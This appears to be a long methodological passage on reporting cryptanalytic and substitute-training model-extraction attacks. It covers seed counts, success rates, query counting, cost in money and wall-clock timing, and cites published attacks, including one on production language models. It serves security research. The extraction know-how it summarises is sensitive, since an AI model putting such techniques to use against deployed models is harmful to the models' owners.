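The median barely depends on how slow the slowest run was, so it describes a typical run well. The range is easy to understand but tends to widen as runs are added, so papers should report the number of runs with it.

A log scale treats a change from 50 to 500 seconds as equal to one from 500 to 5,000, which suits running times because we usually compare them as ratios. It also keeps the interval above zero. The interval here runs from under a minute to more than five hours, which fairly reflects how little we can learn from four such runs. However, the geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean, which is the one people need when budgeting computer time.

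To get the bootstrap interval, we draw four run times at random from the four observed, allowing repeats, and compute their mean. We repeat this thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the means. This interval looks the most precise, but only because the resamples cannot include a run faster or slower than those observed. Krishnamachari warns that such intervals are too optimistic with fewer than about eight runs.

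Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend using at least 20 random seeds. They compared five runs of a reinforcement-learning algorithm with five more of the same algorithm, and both a t-test and a bootstrap test showed a significant difference. Over many such comparisons with five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

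With only four runs, the best summary is a list of all four results. It takes no more space than a mean and an interval, and readers can compute whatever they need from it.

Variances are the least helpful choice, because their units are squared and they cannot be compared with the mean. For the slower 64-wide MNIST network, Foerster and colleagues give a mean of 4.9 million queries and a variance of 2.8 × 10^13. The standard deviation is therefore 5.3 million queries, or 108% of the mean, compared with 15% for the random-data network of the same shape. The MNIST network's variance is about 1,500 times as large as the random-data network's, although its spread relative to the mean is about seven times as large.

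### How many targets and how many runs

In a crossed design, the experimenter trains several targets and runs the attack on every one of them with the same set of extraction seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a design of this kind in reinforcement learning, to separate differences between training seeds from differences between the maps on which the trained systems are tested. For extraction, the logarithm of the running time can be split into an overall mean, an effect of the target, an effect of the extraction seed, and a remainder for luck specific to that pair. With a targets and b extraction seeds, the variance of the overall average is:

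σ²(target)/a + σ²(seed)/b + σ²(remainder)/(ab)

The middle term is probably small, because the same random line crosses different boundaries in different networks, and there is no obvious reason why a seed that is lucky on one target would be lucky on another. The first term shrinks only when the experimenter adds targets.

We can get crude values from the two 64-wide MNIST networks. Their means differ by almost a factor of ten, which gives a target variance of about 0.5 when we measure times in powers of ten. The spread across extraction seeds gives a remainder of about 0.05. Ignoring the middle term, 20 runs could be divided as follows:

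| Targets × extraction seeds | Standard error of the typical time |
|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | a factor of 5.1 |
| 5 × 4 | a factor of 2.1 |
| 10 × 2 | a factor of 1.7 |
| 20 × 1 | a factor of 1.5 |

Using a new target for every run gives the most precise average, but separating variation between targets from variation between extraction seeds requires at least two runs per target. Ten targets with two extraction seeds each is a sensible compromise. A different split would suit networks like 784-16x3-1, where the extraction seed alone changed the extraction time by a factor of about 20 or more.

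Research on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks supports putting effort into the larger source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models for five tasks, changing one random choice at a time. Holding a choice fixed made repeated results more alike, so averaging them removed less of the error. Even in the task where varying only the initial weights helped most, the average of many such runs was only about as precise as the average of two fully independent ones. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a similar result for language models trained in two stages. Averages of a gender-bias measure over five second-stage runs for each first-stage model had a standard deviation of 0.11. Regrouping the runs at random reduced it to 0.05, so most of the variation came from the first stage.

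Comparing two attacks takes far fewer runs if both attack the same targets, because a difficult target then slows both. *Memory or a Clock?* gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference within a pair. If a hard target slows both attacks by the same factor, only the two remainders contribute to V, which is about 0.1. Detecting a twofold speed-up then takes about 9 targets, with each attack run once on each target. If each attack had its own targets, it would take about 96 per attack. Detecting a 1.2-fold speed-up, typical of the total improvement Foerster and colleagues report on random-data networks, would take about 126 shared targets.

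These numbers are optimistic because they are based on two networks, and a hard target does not always slow both attacks equally. Colas and colleagues advise estimating the spread from at least 20 preliminary runs and then using more runs than the formula gives.

General advice on the number of runs varies because the number needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 seeds and considers 30 comfortable. Bouthillier and colleagues arrive at 29 for detecting that one method beats another in at least 75% of paired runs. For reinforcement-learning results with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain and 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

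Estimating a mean accurately can take even more runs than comparing two attacks. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) gives a formula for the number of runs needed to estimate a mean to within a chosen percentage. For the second layer of 784-16x3-1, a margin of 10% would take about 224 runs, or 115 hours of computing at the published mean time. That is feasible for a small network, but when one run takes 36 hours, researchers may have to report two or three runs as case studies and avoid claiming a general speed-up.

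### The cost of a success

Another problem with the mean of 1,854 seconds is that three of the four runs behind it failed. In the comparison of depths, it made the second layer of the three-layer network look slower to recover than that of 784-16x8-1, which averaged 470 seconds. But the one run of the four that recovered the layer correctly took 54 seconds. A paper should report the times of successful and failed runs separately, along with the number of each.

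A report also has to define success. Across the four runs, the attack recovered 45 of 64 neurons, or 70%, but it recovered the complete layer in only one run. If the attack needs the complete layer to continue to the next one, its success rate is 25%.

An attacker can try again with a new extraction seed after a failure. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

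expected cost per success = average cost per attempt / p

Dividing the average time per attempt, 1,854 seconds, by the success rate of 0.25 gives an expected time of about two hours per success. The average has to include failed attempts because the attacker spends time on those too. But one success in four attempts is compatible with any success rate from about 0.6% to 81%. Even if we treat the average time as exact, the expected time per success could be anywhere from 38 minutes to more than three days. Four successes in four attempts would not show that the attack is reliable either, because an attack that fails half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row.

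The attacker also has to notice a failure without the true weights that an experimenter can check against. Foerster and colleagues found that a wrong signature usually causes repeated errors during sign recovery, and that about 100 queries give a strong indication of the problem. The time and queries reported per success should include such checks. Their 98-minute figure excludes reruns, although they note that one or two signatures sometimes come out wrong and that the attack then has to repeat the step.

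Retrying a failed run helps only if it failed by chance. If an attack always succeeds on one target and always fails on another, the pooled success rate is 50%. That rate suggests two attempts per success, but no number of attempts would extract the second target. An unreachable weight can cause this kind of failure. Papers should therefore report the success rate for each target before averaging.

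### Runs stopped at a time limit

Foerster and colleagues gave up on some layers of 784-16x8-1 after 36 hours, so we know only that a full recovery of those layers would have taken longer. The 36 hours are a lower bound and should not be averaged with finishing times.

Suppose three runs of an attack finish in 2, 5 and 9 hours, and a fourth is stopped unfinished at a 36-hour limit. Dropping the fourth run gives a mean of 5.3 hours, which makes the attack look faster because one run failed. Counting it as 36 hours gives 13 hours, which is only a lower bound on the mean. The median is 7 hours however long the fourth run would have taken. If more than half the runs hit the limit, the median is known only to exceed the limit.

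A graph of the share of runs completed by each point in time shows all of this at once. When runs have different limits, a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard method from medical statistics, estimates the same share by counting each unfinished run only for as long as it lasted. It assumes that the reason for stopping a run was unrelated to how close the run was to finishing. Runs that ended with wrong neurons need a separate count, because more time would not have made them successes.

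The time limit can also change which attack wins. If one attack finishes in an hour on half the targets and never on the rest, while another always takes ten hours, the first looks better with a five-hour limit and the second with a 24-hour limit. This happens with fuzzers, programs that search for software bugs by trying random inputs. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes work by Klees and colleagues, who reran published comparisons and found that the winner depended on the time limit.

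A shorter time limit can even reduce the expected time per success. If the attacker had abandoned every attempt on the 784-16x3-1 layer after 100 seconds, and a quarter of attempts still succeeded in 54 seconds, that time would fall from two hours to about six minutes. We chose the limit after seeing the times, so the reduction is probably exaggerated. A fair test would choose the limit using some targets and measure the time per success on others.

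### Random choices in substitute training

When the attacker trains a substitute model, randomness affects how long the attack takes and limits how closely the copy can match the target. Jagielski and colleagues tested this limit by giving the attacker the target's exact training set-up, including its data, and found 93.4% agreement between Fashion-MNIST networks. They also measured agreement with some random choices held fixed, using ten models for each condition.

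| Random choices held fixed | Test images | Images altered to fool the target | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Batch order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Models trained with the same initial weights and batch order (the order in which training examples are grouped and shown to the model) still disagreed on 6.3% of test images. The only remaining differences were small ones in how the graphics processor carried out the arithmetic. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with the exact training data could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%, because the attacker does not know the target's random choices.

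The limit applies to this dataset and training set-up. In the same paper, substitutes for a house-number classifier reached 97.6% fidelity with 4,000 queries. A fidelity of 93% would therefore be close to the limit on Fashion-MNIST but leave plenty of room for improvement on house numbers. A benchmark could measure the limit for each task by training several models on the target's own data and reporting how often they agree.

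Substitute-training papers also need several seeds for the target and several for the substitute. In their recommendations, Oliynyk and colleagues ask for enough detail to reproduce the experiments but do not mention seeds or repeated runs. Jagielski and colleagues compared two ways of training a substitute, with five trials of each. With 250 queries on images of house numbers, the average accuracies were 95.8% and 79.3%, a gap much larger than the variation between trials. Five trials are enough to establish a difference of that size, but not one of half a percentage point.

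The Fashion-MNIST experiment also shows why a training seed is not enough to identify a target, even when the goal is to recover parameters. Two laboratories can use the same data, code and seed and still get different weights. In one of the five tasks Bouthillier and colleagues studied, training was not repeatable even with every seed fixed.

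## Counting and normalising queries

Query counts should be the easiest results to compare between papers because they don't depend on the attacker's computer, but researchers include different things in them. Some also divide the count by the size of the network or of its training set, which can reverse the ranking of the results.

### What to count

Each input counts separately, so an attacker who sends 1,000 images in a single request has made 1,000 queries. The count should include:

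- every input used to estimate a slope, and every step of a binary search
- inputs used to refine weights that the attack has already recovered
- inputs the attacker uses to check the copy or to decide when to stop training it
- queries from failed runs, retries and abandoned branches

An attack's query count should not include the queries the evaluator uses to test the copy. Carlini and colleagues compared their copies with the targets on a billion random inputs, while their attack on the 784-128-1 network took about three million queries. Including the test queries would have made that attack's count more than 300 times as large.

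Inputs that the attacker runs through the partial copy also don't count as queries. Once Carlini and colleagues had recovered some layers, they saved queries by calculating where the critical points of those layers lay along a line and searching only the stretches in between. They also found a way to locate each new point with fewer queries. Binary search takes about p queries for p bits of precision. Instead, they measured the output and slope at one input on each side of the point and calculated where the two resulting lines meet. This takes four queries, plus a fifth to check that the network's output there matches the calculation. If it doesn't, more than one neuron has switched and the search has to continue.

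Retrying failed runs can add far more queries than checking whether a run succeeded. On the second layer of the 784-16x3-1 network, Foerster and colleagues used an average of 9.7 million queries per run, but only one run in four recovered the whole layer correctly. That is about 39 million queries per success, an estimate with the same wide uncertainty as the time per success.

A paper should also separate measured counts from estimates. *Normal Alignment* reports measured query counts for MNIST but estimates for CIFAR-10, because the researchers calculated the orientation of the decision boundary directly from the target's weights.

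### Testing sign combinations in parallel

An attack can use many times more queries without taking much longer. The sign test of Foerster and colleagues leaves some neurons undecided, with only 50% to 60% of trials agreeing on a sign. If x neurons are undecided, their signs have 2^x possible combinations. The researchers propose extracting the next layer under every combination in parallel on separate machines, and stopping an extraction when errors show that its signs are wrong. With enough machines, this takes about as long as one extraction, but each extraction sends its own queries.

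Suppose five first-layer neurons of a 784-64x2-1 network are undecided. One extraction of the second layer takes about three million queries, so 32 branches could take 97 million. The branches can share the general search for critical points, but not the targeted search for missing weights. If the general search accounted for half the queries, the total would fall to about 50 million, and it would fall further if wrong branches stopped early. With ten undecided neurons, the most that Foerster and colleagues consider reasonable, the 1,024 branches could take up to about 3.1 billion queries. They did not implement the branching, so their published counts exclude it.

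Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that testing signs this way takes exponentially many queries. They avoided this by first collecting a varied set of critical points for one neuron in the next layer. Some set of weights and a bias will make that neuron's sum zero at every point if the guessed signs are right, but almost certainly not if they are wrong. The attacker can test every guess on the stored points, so 1,024 guesses take no more queries than one, although the computation still doubles with each undecided neuron.

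*Normal Alignment* reports that an older hard-label method would leave 2^52 sign guesses on one network and 2^82 on another. The results table lists these guesses under time and adds no queries for them, which is correct only if the attacker can test each guess on points already collected.

### A worked example

The headline run of Foerster and colleagues was on a 784-64x2-1 network trained on MNIST. These are their mean query counts over four extraction seeds:

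| | Earlier code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 9,272,363 | 5,157,296 |
| Second hidden layer | 4,630,078 | 3,046,048 |
| Total | 13,902,441 | 8,203,344 |
| Total per parameter | 255 | 151 |

The last row uses the correct count of 54,465 parameters. With the 16,721 given in the abstract, the new code would appear to need 491 queries per parameter.

The totals leave out refinement, reruns, branches for undecided signs and the output layer, which needs at least 65 queries. But they may be too high in one respect, because the researchers attacked each layer in a separate run. A complete attack could keep any second-layer critical points it found while working on the first layer.

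The new code used 41% fewer queries, but faster sign recovery explains only about 2% of the saving. Each trial of the sign test takes five queries, so cutting the trials from 200 to 15 saves 925 queries per neuron. That is about 118,000 queries for 128 neurons, out of 5.7 million saved in total. Most of the rest must come from signature recovery, and some of it may be due to chance. The new code's query count for the second layer had a standard deviation of about 3.3 million across extraction seeds, which is twice the difference between the two codes on that layer.

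Dividing both query counts by 54,465 doesn't change this comparison, because the earlier code still needs 1.7 times as many queries. Normalising could help only when the targets differ, and then the choice of denominator matters a great deal.

### Queries per parameter, per neuron and per layer

Carlini and colleagues used the 2020 attack on six networks, so it is a good test of the first two denominators. The parameter counts here include weights but not biases, and are recounted from the architecture strings.

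| Network | Queries | Per weight | Per hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 602,000 | 24 | 18,800 |
| 784-128-1 | 2,966,000 | 30 | 23,200 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 371,000 | 92 | 6,200 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 228,000 | 206 | 5,700 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 140,000 | 227 | 3,500 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 65,500 | 312 | 3,300 |

The attack looks most efficient on the two image networks if we count queries per weight, but least efficient if we count them per neuron. A first-layer neuron in 784-32-1 has 784 incoming weights, and the attacker can measure all of them at one critical point. The queries used to find that point are therefore divided among 784 weights, compared with 10 in the smallest network. But measuring 784 weights takes more queries than measuring 10, so the number of queries per neuron is higher.

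Queries per parameter are only useful for comparing attacks on networks of similar shape. Someone comparing a new attack on a 10-10-10-1 network with this one on a 784-32-1 network could make either attack look better by choosing what to divide the query count by.

An average over the whole network also combines layers that need very different numbers of queries per parameter. In the worked example, the new code used 103 queries per parameter in the first layer and 732 in the second. The range is far wider elsewhere in the results of Foerster and colleagues. The output layer of 784-16x8-1 took about 6 queries per parameter, while the third hidden layer of 784-16x3-1 took 44 million queries for 272 parameters, or about 162,000 each.

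Separate counts for each layer avoid this averaging, but a layer's count can depend on the rest of the network. The first layer of 784-16x8-1 took 5.4 million queries, slightly more than the first layer of 784-64x2-1, despite having a quarter as many parameters. Both networks have 128 hidden neurons, and a random search uses queries on critical points from all of them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that finding at least two points for every neuron takes many more than N log N points, where N is the number of neurons in the whole network. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but the total number of neurons may predict the first layer's query count better than the layer's own size.

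Per-layer query counts also stop being useful when an attack collects its points for all layers at the start. In Ito and colleagues' hard-label attack on an MNIST network with four hidden layers, collecting the points took 5.3 billion queries, and recovering the layers afterwards took about 840,000. There is no natural way to divide the 5.3 billion among the layers.

### Queries per training example

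Papers on substitute training usually report fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, with 10,000 to 50,000 especially common. Hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000 or between 500,000 and a million. Many experiments on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers used more than a million, mainly because data-free attacks query with synthetic images and usually need millions of them. An attacker with real images can run out of them, so a low count may only reflect the size of a dataset.

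Oliynyk and colleagues divided the number of queries by the number of examples used to train the target, to account for task difficulty. Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 100 queries per example means five million queries.

They interpret the second figure as the number of queries needed to replace what the target learns from one training image. This interpretation is too strong, because an attack may have stopped improving well before it used all its queries. The ratio also depends on how much new information the training examples add. If the owner doubled the training set with near-copies of the same images, the ratio would halve, but the model would be no easier to steal. If the target started from pre-trained weights, it is also unclear whether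 to count the pre-training examples.

The ratio of queries to training images means very little for parameter recovery, because the number of queries the attack needs depends on the trained weights, not on how many images were used to train them. The worked example comes to 137 queries per MNIST training image, which is in the range of a data-free attack.

### Queries per bit of output

An attacker who sees only labels learns less from each answer, which suggests normalising query counts by the amount of information received. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used about 2.1 billion queries to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels. They compare this with a raw-output attack on the same layers that used 164 million queries. If each raw answer consists of ten 64-bit numbers, the raw-output attacker received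 about 105 billion bits. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the hard-label attacker received less than 7 billion bits.

The raw-output attack therefore needed 13 times fewer queries but 15 times more bits. The higher bit count seems a poor reason to call it less efficient, because most of those bits are of little use. The answers to neighbouring inputs are nearly the same, and the last digits are rounding error.

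Bits are more useful for estimating the fewest queries that any attack could need. The four-layer MNIST network of Ito and colleagues has 13,546 parameters. Specifying each to about 17 bits, roughly the precision they reached, takes 230,000 bits. Without prior knowledge of the weights, an attacker would need at least 69,000 labels to get that much information. The actual attack used about 77,000 times as many. A better attack might need far fewer, but nobody knows how close it could get to the minimum.

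### Budget and need

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is the limit set by the service, the attacker's money or a monitoring system. Papers often use the terms interchangeably, and the survey could report only the largest number of queries each paper used, because the number needed was too hard to work out. According to earlier research that they cite, most deployed models could not be queried from outside at all, and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, although a monitoring defence can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries.

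The hard-label results of Ito and colleagues show how easily a reader can mistake the query budget for the number of queries an extraction needs. Queries rose from 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) for their MNIST network with four hidden layers to 2^36.62 (106 billion) for the one with six, while parameters rose by only 4%, from 13,546 to 14,090. Queries per parameter therefore rose from about 390,000 to 7.5 million, and a reader could conclude that two extra layers make a network 20 times as hard to extract.

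But the researchers chose to collect 20,000 bends for the smaller network and 400,000 for the larger one, with the same number of queries per bend, so nearly all of the increase comes from that choice. It was probably sensible, because when they examined 20,000 bends from each six-layer network, some layers had fewer recognisable neurons than they should. This could mean that there were too few bends or that some neurons were dead. The attack may have needed anywhere between 20,000 and 400,000 bends, or even fewer than 20,000 if dead neurons explain the gaps.

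The queries made after collection are better evidence that depth matters, because they depended on what was still missing. They rose by a factor of 15, from about 840,000 to 12.8 million. This comparison is still imperfect, because the two attacks started with different numbers of bends.

The researchers could use the 400,000 stored bends to estimate how many the recovery steps need. They could draw random subsets of 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000, run the recovery steps on each and report the smallest subset that works reliably. They would need new queries only for the later searches, which are a tiny part of the total.

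### Comparing attacks at the same budget

When two attacks reach different levels of accuracy with different numbers of queries, the simplest way to compare them is to give both the same budget. Ito and colleagues did this in their sign-recovery test. With 50 bends per neuron, their method recovered 506 of 510 signs and the older one recovered 337. The older method's accuracy fell from 82% in the second layer to 53% in the fifth, hardly better than guessing.

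However, 50 bends suit the new method. Its test statistic is the average difference between the two sides of the boundary divided by its standard error, and the researchers treat an absolute value of 3 as high confidence. In their approximate model, with half the neurons active, the expected value after N bends is:

T ≈ 4√N / √80 ≈ 0.45√N

This reaches 3 at about 45 bends. In the experiment, the new method gave high-confidence answers for 456 neurons, and all of them were correct. The older method, which was designed for far more bends, gave no high-confidence answers.

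A single budget therefore cannot show how the methods compare in general. At 1,000 bends per neuron, the older method might catch up, or it might level off because it gets some neurons' signs wrong however many bends it uses. Plotting the share of correct signs at 25, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 bends per neuron would show which happens and let readers look up the result for the budget they consider realistic.

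In a real attack, the two methods would also need different numbers of queries for the same number of bends. The new method only does calculations on bends the attacker already has, while the older one would need further queries to walk along the boundary. Nobody counted those queries, because the test let the older method look inside the network. At an equal number of queries, the new method's lead would be larger.

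*Normal Alignment* compares its sign-recovery method with an older one at an equal budget of 200 bends per neuron on an MNIST network. Each bend gives a vote on the sign, and 68.74% of the new method's votes were correct, compared with 60.89% of the older method's. But the main results table uses 200 bends per neuron for the new method and 1,000 for the older one, with totals of 439 million and 1.83 billion queries. The older method used about a sixth fewer queries per bend, so the 4.2-fold reduction in total queries comes entirely from the choice of budgets.

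The new method is still clearly better in that experiment. Combined with an algebraic step, it found all 320 signs, while the older method, combined with a similar step, found 296 despite its larger budget. But 4.2 does not measure how many fewer queries the new method needs, because the older method did not find all the signs.

Even the number of bends can overstate how much usable information a method gets. In the eighth layer of a CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, only 2.26% of bends gave the older method a vote, so 1,000 bends produced about 23 votes. The new method got a vote from every bend. Papers should therefore report bends, votes and queries separately.

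Two attacks can also use the same number of queries but differ greatly in running time. Chen and colleagues replaced the step that sorts bends by neuron but kept the step that collects them. On the first layer of a 64-64x4-10 network, the old and new versions both used about 20.7 million queries, but the new one was nearly 20 times faster. Reporting the query counts helps here because it confirms that the speedup is purely computational.

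### Cost in money

A price is easier to understand than a query count. If a service charged $1 per thousand queries, the worked example would cost about $8,200 with the new code and $13,900 with the earlier code. The hard-label attack on the six-layer MNIST network would cost $106 million, although a model like that can be trained on a laptop. Even at 1,000 queries a second, this attack would take more than three years.

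Oliynyk and colleagues recommend estimating the monetary cost of attacks where possible, but point out that the price of queries leaves out the cost of training the substitute and finding a good architecture for it. Comparing an attack's cost with the cost of building the target is even harder, because there is no standard way to estimate the cost of building the target.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack on deployed language models with a reported price. The last layer of such a model multiplies an internal vector by a large matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues collected many sets of scores and used them to recover this matrix for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to transformations that leave the scores unchanged. The queries cost less than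 $20, and the team estimated that recovering the corresponding matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

These prices are for extracting one layer, so they are not comparable with the cost of extracting a whole network. They also depended on interface features that let the attackers work out scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack, and OpenAI has since retired Ada and Babbage, so nobody can repeat the $20 extraction. Language-model services usually charge by text length, so two attacks with the same number of queries can have very different bills. A paper that gives a cost in money should also give the date, the price list, the number of queries, and the amount of text sent and received, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

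## Framework, hardware and wall-clock time

Foerster and colleagues timed two implementations of the same sign-recovery algorithm. The original, by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, used TensorFlow and sent each query through its predict() function. Foerster and colleagues moved the algorithm to JAX and computed each answer as a matrix multiplication, because the signature-recovery code already worked that way. The number of queries stayed the same, but the time for the second layer of a 100-50x2-1 network fell from 844.72 to 20.47 seconds.

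Recovering that layer's signatures took 206.65 seconds. In TensorFlow, sign recovery therefore took four times as long as signature recovery and looked like the bottleneck. After the port, it took a tenth as long. The order reversed on all ten networks tested. Later work, including *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), describes signature recovery as the main bottleneck.

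The table gives times in seconds for four of the ten networks, all trained on random data. The original method tests each neuron 200 times, and the faster version by Foerster and colleagues tests it 15 times.

| Network | Signatures, older code | Signs, 200 trials, TensorFlow | Signs, 200 trials, JAX | Signs, 15 trials, TensorFlow | Signs, 15 trials, JAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-5x2-1 | 18.08 | 156.54 | 0.82 | 6.00 | 0.05 |
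| 20-10x2-1 | 13.38 | 184.63 | 1.59 | 13.16 | 0.12 |
| 50-25x2-1 | 29.34 | 439.40 | 4.98 | 30.50 | 0.34 |
| 100-50x2-1 | 206.65 | 844.72 | 20.47 | 61.21 | 1.82 |

Each trial takes about five queries, so 200 trials on each of 50 neurons take about 50,000 queries. The running times therefore work out to 16.9 milliseconds per query in TensorFlow and 0.41 in JAX. On nine of the ten networks, the TensorFlow figure is between 15.9 and 18.5 milliseconds, regardless of network size. Nearly all of the TensorFlow time was therefore probably a fixed overhead per query, most likely from calling predict().

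A fixed overhead like this also hides how an algorithm's running time scales. From 20-10x2-1 to 100-50x2-1, the number of neurons in the layer rises fivefold, while the time for 200 trials rises 4.6-fold in TensorFlow and 13-fold in JAX. Someone who had only the TensorFlow times would underestimate how long much larger networks take.

The JAX port was 191 times faster than the TensorFlow version on the smallest network and 41 times faster on the largest, and the factor would probably keep shrinking as the arithmetic grew. These figures don't measure the general difference in speed between the frameworks, because TensorFlow can also multiply matrices without predict(), or answer many queries in one call, and either change might have removed most of the gap.

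### Waiting for answers and computing

The running time of an attack has two parts, the time spent getting answers from the oracle and the time the attacker spends processing them. If the attacker sends one request at a time and does nothing else while waiting, the total is roughly:

T = (Q / B) × L + Q × c + A

Q is the number of queries and B is the number sent in each request. L is the fixed delay per request, c is the time the oracle takes to process one query, and A is the time the attacker spends on its own computation. A service's rate limit acts like a larger c, so a limit of 1,000 queries a second sets an effective c of at least one millisecond. An attacker who computes while waiting for responses finishes sooner than the formula predicts.

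The TensorFlow code fits this formula with B = 1. The port saved 824 seconds over about 50,000 queries, so L was about 16.5 milliseconds, even though the network ran on the same computer as the attack.

An online service adds a delay to each request. The headline extraction by Foerster and colleagues used about 8.2 million queries and took 98 minutes with a local oracle, an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query including computation. Sending the same queries one at a time to a service with a 10-millisecond delay would take about 23 hours, not counting computation. Sending them in batches of 100 would reduce the total delay to 14 minutes.

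Whether the attacker can use batches depends on the step. Measuring the slope along every input of a 784-input network takes 785 queries, which the attacker knows in advance and can send together. In a binary search, each query depends on the answer to the one before. But searches along different lines are independent, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out, so the attacker can run a thousand side by side and send one query from each in every batch. A paper should therefore report the number of successive rounds of queries as well as the total. An attack with ten million queries in 5,000 rounds could run faster against a remote service than one with a million queries in a million rounds.

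The next table applies the 10-millisecond delay to published results. The times for Liu and colleagues are for signature recovery in idealised runs.

| Attack and network | Queries | Reported time | Queries per second | Delay at 10 ms per query, unbatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, 784-64x2-1 | 8.2 million | 98 min | 1,400 | 23 hours |
| Liu and colleagues, 784-8x8-1 | 209 million | 2 h 6 min | 27,700 | 24 days |
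| Liu and colleagues, 784-16x8-1 | 374 million | 11 h 17 min | 9,200 | 43 days |
| Liu and colleagues, 3072-8x8-10 | 884 million | 27 h 38 min | 8,900 | 102 days |

Liu and colleagues used the same model of processor throughout, but their query rate varied threefold between networks, so we can't estimate an attack's running time by dividing its query count by a standard rate.

The delay can also change which attack is faster. On the first layer of a 784-16x8-1 network, Foerster and colleagues needed 5.4 million queries and 2 hours 46 minutes to recover the signatures. Liu and colleagues, in their end-to-end run, needed 13.5 million queries but only 21 minutes 35 seconds. The second attack saves about 8,700 seconds and spends 8.15 million more queries, so the two would tie at an extra delay of:

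8,700 s / 8.15 million ≈ 1.1 ms per query

With a longer delay and no batching, the attack with fewer queries would finish first. The exact figure means little, because the two teams used different computers and separately trained networks. But one millisecond is a short delay for an internet request, so a ranking based on a local oracle may not hold for an online service.

### From a faster step to a faster attack

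On the second layers of the same ten networks, Foerster and colleagues made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster but the whole attack only 1.01 to 2.52 times faster. Nearly all of the gain in sign recovery comes from running fewer trials. Cutting them from 200 to 15 should make it 13.3 times faster, and the average speedup over the ten networks is 13.7. The highest speedup, 16.4, is for the smallest network, where the time fell from 0.82 to 0.05 seconds. These times are rounded to hundredths of a second, so the true ratio could be from about 15 to 18.

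Amdahl's law explains why the total gain is so much smaller. If a step takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, then:

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

On the 100-50x2-1 network in JAX, sign recovery took 9% of the time, so making it 11 times faster speeds up the whole attack by a factor of 1.09. Removing it would give only 1.10. The reported overall speedup is 1.21 because signature recovery also became faster, falling from 206.65 to 186.53 seconds.

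In the original TensorFlow code, sign recovery took 80% of the running time, so the same cut in trials would have made the whole attack 3.9 times faster with no change to signature recovery. The value of improving one step therefore depends on how well the other steps are implemented. Foerster and colleagues could have reported a 464-fold speed-up for sign recovery on this network by comparing their finished JAX code with the original TensorFlow code. They ported the older method to JAX first, so their comparison excludes the effect of changing libraries.

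The total speed-up of 2.52 on the 70-35x2-1 network is an outlier, since the other nine lie between 1.01 and 1.21. Signature recovery time on this network fell from 107.70 to 46.15 seconds. The older code had taken longer on it than on the next two larger networks, so an unlucky search may explain part of the gain. Averages over four extraction seeds are better evidence for the improved signature step. On the second layer of a 64-wide MNIST network, discarding redundant critical points made signature recovery twice as fast but reduced queries only by a factor of 1.2, probably because the attack had fewer points to sort.

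The paper also reports a total speed-up of up to 6.6, which is harder to defend because it compares the older attack with refinement, the step that sharpens the recovered weights, to the new attack without it. On the 20-10x2-1 network, this comparison gives a speed-up of 6.0. Refinement took about 10.8 of the new code's 13.3 seconds. If it took equally long in the older code, leaving it out of both would reduce the speed-up to about 1.7.

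Foerster and colleagues justify leaving refinement out on the grounds that it can run in parallel with the next layer's extraction. That would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation, and the older attack could do the same. Their proposal to test undecided signs in parallel would also shorten the wait without reducing the total computation, since 32 branches can use up to 32 times as much processor time as one.

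Researchers in high-performance computing have complained about such comparisons for decades. Hager's *Fooling the masses with performance results on parallel computers* reprints a satirical list that David Bailey published in 1991. One item on it is presenting the speed of an inner kernel as the speed of the whole application. Bailey's *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (2009) gave real examples from peer-reviewed papers and proposed reporting guidelines. For model extraction, the easiest safeguard is to report the seconds spent on each step before and after the change, so that readers can work out the total.

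### The 98-minute extraction

In their main result, Foerster and colleagues extracted a 784-64x2-1 MNIST network in 98 minutes, compared with about 150 minutes for the older attack, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Extraction time fell from 138 minutes to 90 for the first hidden layer and from 12 to 8 for the second. The output layer took 0.0008 seconds.

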